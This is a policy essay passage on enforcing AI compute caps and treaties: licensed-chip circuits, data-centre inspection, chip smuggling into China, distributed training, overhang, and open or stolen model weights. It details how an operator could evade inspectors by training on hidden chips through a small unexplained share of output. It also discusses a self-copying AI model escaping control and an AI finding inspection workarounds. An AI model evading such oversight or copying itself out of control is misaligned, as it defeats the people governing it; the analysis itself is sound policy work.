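One design for a licensed chip spreads 10,000 circuits across it, each of which disables part of the chip when the licence runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up about half a percent of the transistors on an H100. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop controls built into the hardware, and four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. A government that ordered them today would have to rely on inspectors and power switches until the early 2030s.

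These controls would not have to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but not thousands of chips one by one. Ansari therefore suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. A flaw that a government secretly added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

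The hardest data centre to inspect would be one that is allowed to run existing models but not train new ones. Slow connections between racks of servers would hinder ordinary training there, but an operator could get around this with reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to have a model attempt problems. This is inference, so a cheating operator could generate the attempts on the 95 percent of its chips that inspectors watch, then use a hidden 5 percent to train the model on the best ones.

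A cheat would have to get the attempts out of the data centre and the improved model back in. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the data centre's outputs to check that they came from the approved model, but AI chips don't always give exactly the same result for the same calculation. Early prototypes of this check leave about 1 percent of the output unexplained, and the cheat could use that 1 percent to send out its best attempts.

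Inspectors could probably block this scheme by meeting any one of three standards:

- They account for more than 95 percent of the data centre's computation or memory, which leaves little room for secret work.
- They wipe the servers' memory every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, which is roughly enough for a rack that exchanges only text, even a 3-gigabyte piece of a model takes more than eight hours to load.
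- They cut the unexplained share of the output from 1 percent to below 0.01 percent.

The early prototypes met none of these standards, although the first and third look achievable. With current training methods, meeting one of them might delay a cheater by a year or more, but an AI system that was good at research might find a workaround much sooner.

Even this scheme needs a fairly large secret site. If China has chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, a hidden 5 percent would equal 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal in one place. If every method of checking failed, inspectors could still have the power cut and make sure it stayed off, but then nobody could use the approved models either.

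### What American export controls show

The closest real test of a limit on chips is the US restriction on selling advanced ones to China, which began in October 2022 and was tightened a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total compute. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

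Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Its second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, was about 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but both rely on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden.

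Customs records suggest the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Some of the smuggling was fairly crude. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a group that put a made-up brand name on Nvidia chips and declared them as generic computer parts. One defendant allegedly helped stage sham inspections. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that a member of Congress said the agency responsible had only 11 officers checking on buyers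 overseas.

American policy has also changed direction several times. On the day officials announced they had broken up the fake-brand network, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips the network had smuggled, to approved Chinese customers. Reuters reports that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about twice as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in the two years before.

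Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in countries such as Singapore. In November 2026, the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s' worth. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

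Despite the leaks, China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Counting smuggled chips would raise the share to about 8 percent. China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

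China's models are much closer to the frontier than its share of compute would suggest. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. An American government agency put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, but an independent index showed the gap holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK AI Security Institute found the gap was narrowing, with leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

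Stanford University's 2026 AI Index goes further and calls the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The Index compares scores, and the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, but a small difference in scores can still take several months to make up. By late November the gap had probably grown again, and Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months.

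Nobody knows how close Chinese models would be if the United States had never restricted chips, so the seven-month gap doesn't measure what the controls achieved. The gap is so small partly because a company can learn from a rival's models without having as many chips, and chip controls do little to stop this. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)).

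A worldwide treaty would have a large advantage over export controls if China signed it, because China's own police could then close down the dealers who sell smuggled chips. Selling those chips is not illegal inside China now, so American officials have to stop a trade that the Chinese authorities tolerate. But inspectors would still have to find the chips that smugglers had already delivered. The AI Futures Project hopes inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the world's chips, which would leave about 300,000 missing. Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already moved twice as much computing power as that into China.

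Slowing China down is also a different goal from making a catastrophe less likely. If the danger comes from the world's most capable model, and an American company builds it, the danger comes just as soon whether the nearest Chinese company is four months behind or fourteen. Export controls could reduce the risk indirectly if American companies used their longer lead to test and secure their models, as Amodei proposes. They could increase it if the companies used the lead to go faster, or if China refused to join a treaty that would keep it in second place. Ansari also cites a model in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. Governments have therefore shown that they can restrict chips, though with many leaks, but not that doing so has made anyone safer.

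### Training across many sites

Limits on cluster size are based on the assumption that a large training run needs many chips in one place, with fast connections between them. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine the results only occasionally. A run called INTELLECT-1 did this every 38 minutes.

Ansari reports that startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is within the range subject to inspection under the MIRI treaty, but well below the level the treaty would ban and less than a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Nobody knows whether these methods can keep pace with the largest training runs.

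Unregistered clusters could still undermine a low cap. If splitting a run across clusters lost no efficiency, about 18 of the largest clusters that the MIRI treaty leaves unregistered could together reach its ban threshold in 100 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 1,800. It would probably be hard to keep everyone involved in such a large operation quiet, so the limit is easier to enforce against a frontier-sized run than against one just over the cap.

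Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that anyone who knows a compute threshold also knows how to evade it, because they only have to split a training run so that the part at each data centre falls below it. Cloud companies could catch some of this by sharing records, as banks do when someone splits up a large deposit, but those records wouldn't cover privately owned chips.

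Barnett suggests limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, since each site has to hold a large model or part of one. Internet providers could also look for unusual traffic patterns, though a competent cheat might disguise them. The treaty's ban on research into distributed training would also help, but it would be unpopular because large companies want to combine data centres in places where electricity is scarce, universities want to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers want to get more out of theirs. Frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods for distributed training in 2026.

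### The overhang argument

Forethought's worry about chips piling up under Plan A is one version of a wider argument that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Unused chips and better methods could both build up during a pause, creating what people call an "overhang". When the pause ended, AI might become much more capable within a few months instead of several years, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new level of ability.

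The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Suppose the total stock of chips grew at that rate during a three-year pause on large training runs, and the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. The table shows how much more developers could do on the day the pause ended.

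| What continues during the pause | Increase after three years |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 2.5^3 × 3^3 ≈ 420 times |
| Research only | 3^3 = 27 times |
| Chip production only | 2.5^3 ≈ 16 times |
| Neither | None |

Companies would have made these gains anyway without the pause, so on these assumptions the danger comes from how suddenly they arrive.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the overhang argument works only if developers can catch up with where they would have been without the limit, and if the limit ends suddenly or fails. Full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, and because a pause would reduce the money, talent and AI help that go into research. A government could also avoid a sudden end by raising the limit gradually.

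AI Impacts looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, and *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when war diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and after somebody put one in a car in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

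AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because investors and skilled people move elsewhere during a ban, and because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules have remained tighter than before the halt.

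AI could be an exception. A reader of the AI Impacts article replied that most technologies progress mainly through research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts had also suggested that a pause would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement. That is less likely if people can still use existing models, because companies would want chips to run them.

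Governments could prevent much of the overhang by limiting chip production as well as training. The MIRI treaty allows limits on chip production, and the hardwired pause requires them. A pause on only the largest training runs is the version most prone to an overhang, because chips and methods could both keep improving.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that people who use this argument often don't make clear whether they think an overhang would make a pause somewhat less useful than it first appears, or worse than not pausing at all. The second claim needs much stronger evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave overhang as a reason for moving quickly in 2023, then set about building far more computing hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this as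 a sign that the argument was an excuse. The new data centres would make any future overhang larger, but Altman's later conduct doesn't refute the argument.

### Open models, stolen models and rival states

Even a perfectly enforced cap would not remove models that people already have. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so a dangerous ability in a closed model could soon be available to anyone.

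| | Cap on training compute | Limits on chips | A developer's operational controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model already released | Can block only large further training | Can block only uses that need many chips | No control over other people's copies |
| Open-weight model not yet built | Can prevent it if it needs more compute than the cap allows | Can delay it | The developer can test it and decide not to release it |
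| Stolen weights | No effect on running the copy | Can block only uses that need many chips | Can prevent the theft, but can't control the copy afterwards |
| Rival state | Works only if the state joins or others can force it to comply | Can slow it down | Can make copying harder, but can't make the rival careful |

A compute cap is most useful if a government imposes it before anyone trains a dangerous model, because adapting an existing model takes very little compute. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training and is too common for regulators to track. Someone who used it to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model would therefore be very hard to catch.

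Encryption, restricted clusters and limits on staff access can keep a model's weights from leaking, but once a copy leaks, the developer's monitors and daily limits no longer apply to it. Barnett warns that a developer could also secretly copy its own model out of secure hardware, much more easily than an outsider could.

The worst case is a model that can copy itself to new computers and pay for them without human help. A cap would not stop such a model once it had escaped. Barnett cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, considers shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics on the ground. Even those measures might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

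Operational controls can hinder rivals that try to copy a company's model. A company that detects customers sending suspicious numbers of similar questions can block them before they collect enough answers to train a copy. Anthropic strengthened its defences against this kind of copying, known as distillation, in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek may be struggling with such measures. But other companies can't control a rival that builds its own model without enough testing. Only a treaty, pressure from other governments or better defences among its possible victims would reduce that risk.

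### What limits cost

The burden of a cap depends heavily on how low it is. At 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would mainly watch a few dozen very large sites, but at 10^24 they would have to track small clusters in universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. According to research cited by Ansari, limits low enough to stop attacks by small AI systems would also disrupt a good deal of harmless academic and business work. As training becomes more efficient, a cap will have to be lowered to keep its effect, so its burden will grow.

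People would also lose any benefits the forbidden models might have brought. AI had contributed to major results in mathematics by late 2026, and stronger models might have helped find new medicines. The MIRI treaty's exceptions for specialised models would reduce this loss, but nobody can say by how much, because the most useful results might have come from the general models that the treaty forbids.

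Inspectors would need to know a lot about how people use computers. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so a regulator could start with those records without seeing customers' data. To prove that a training run followed detailed rules, a developer would have to reveal more, including trade secrets. Some designs would let a chip confirm a single fact, such as the total FLOP, without revealing anything else, but engineers have not finished developing them.

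Whoever controls the chips would gain power over everyone who depends on them. A government that could switch off chips in another country could use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari describes proposals that would require several governments to agree before anyone disabled a chip, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would reach agreement. Countries with few chips would have little say in any of these arrangements.

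Some measures that make inspection easier would also concentrate power in large companies. Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing time from large cloud companies. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but a university that now owns its chips would depend on a company that could raise its prices or refuse to serve it.

Strict limits might also lead some developers to work in secret. Hyperdimensional compares this to the war on drugs, in which governments tried to control the drug trade and pushed much of it underground. The comparison works best for small training runs, which people can hide. Frontier developers need tens of thousands of chips, so hiding would be much harder for them.

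A country that adopted a strict cap on its own would bear most of the burden and might gain little safety. Its leading companies could try to move abroad, and foreign developers could overtake those that stayed. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation. A short pause would be less risky, because it would probably use up only part of the American lead.

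A country acting alone would lose much less by requiring careful operation than by capping compute. Its companies would have to pay for monitoring that foreign competitors might skip, but a national cap at the level of the MIRI treaty would end their frontier training.
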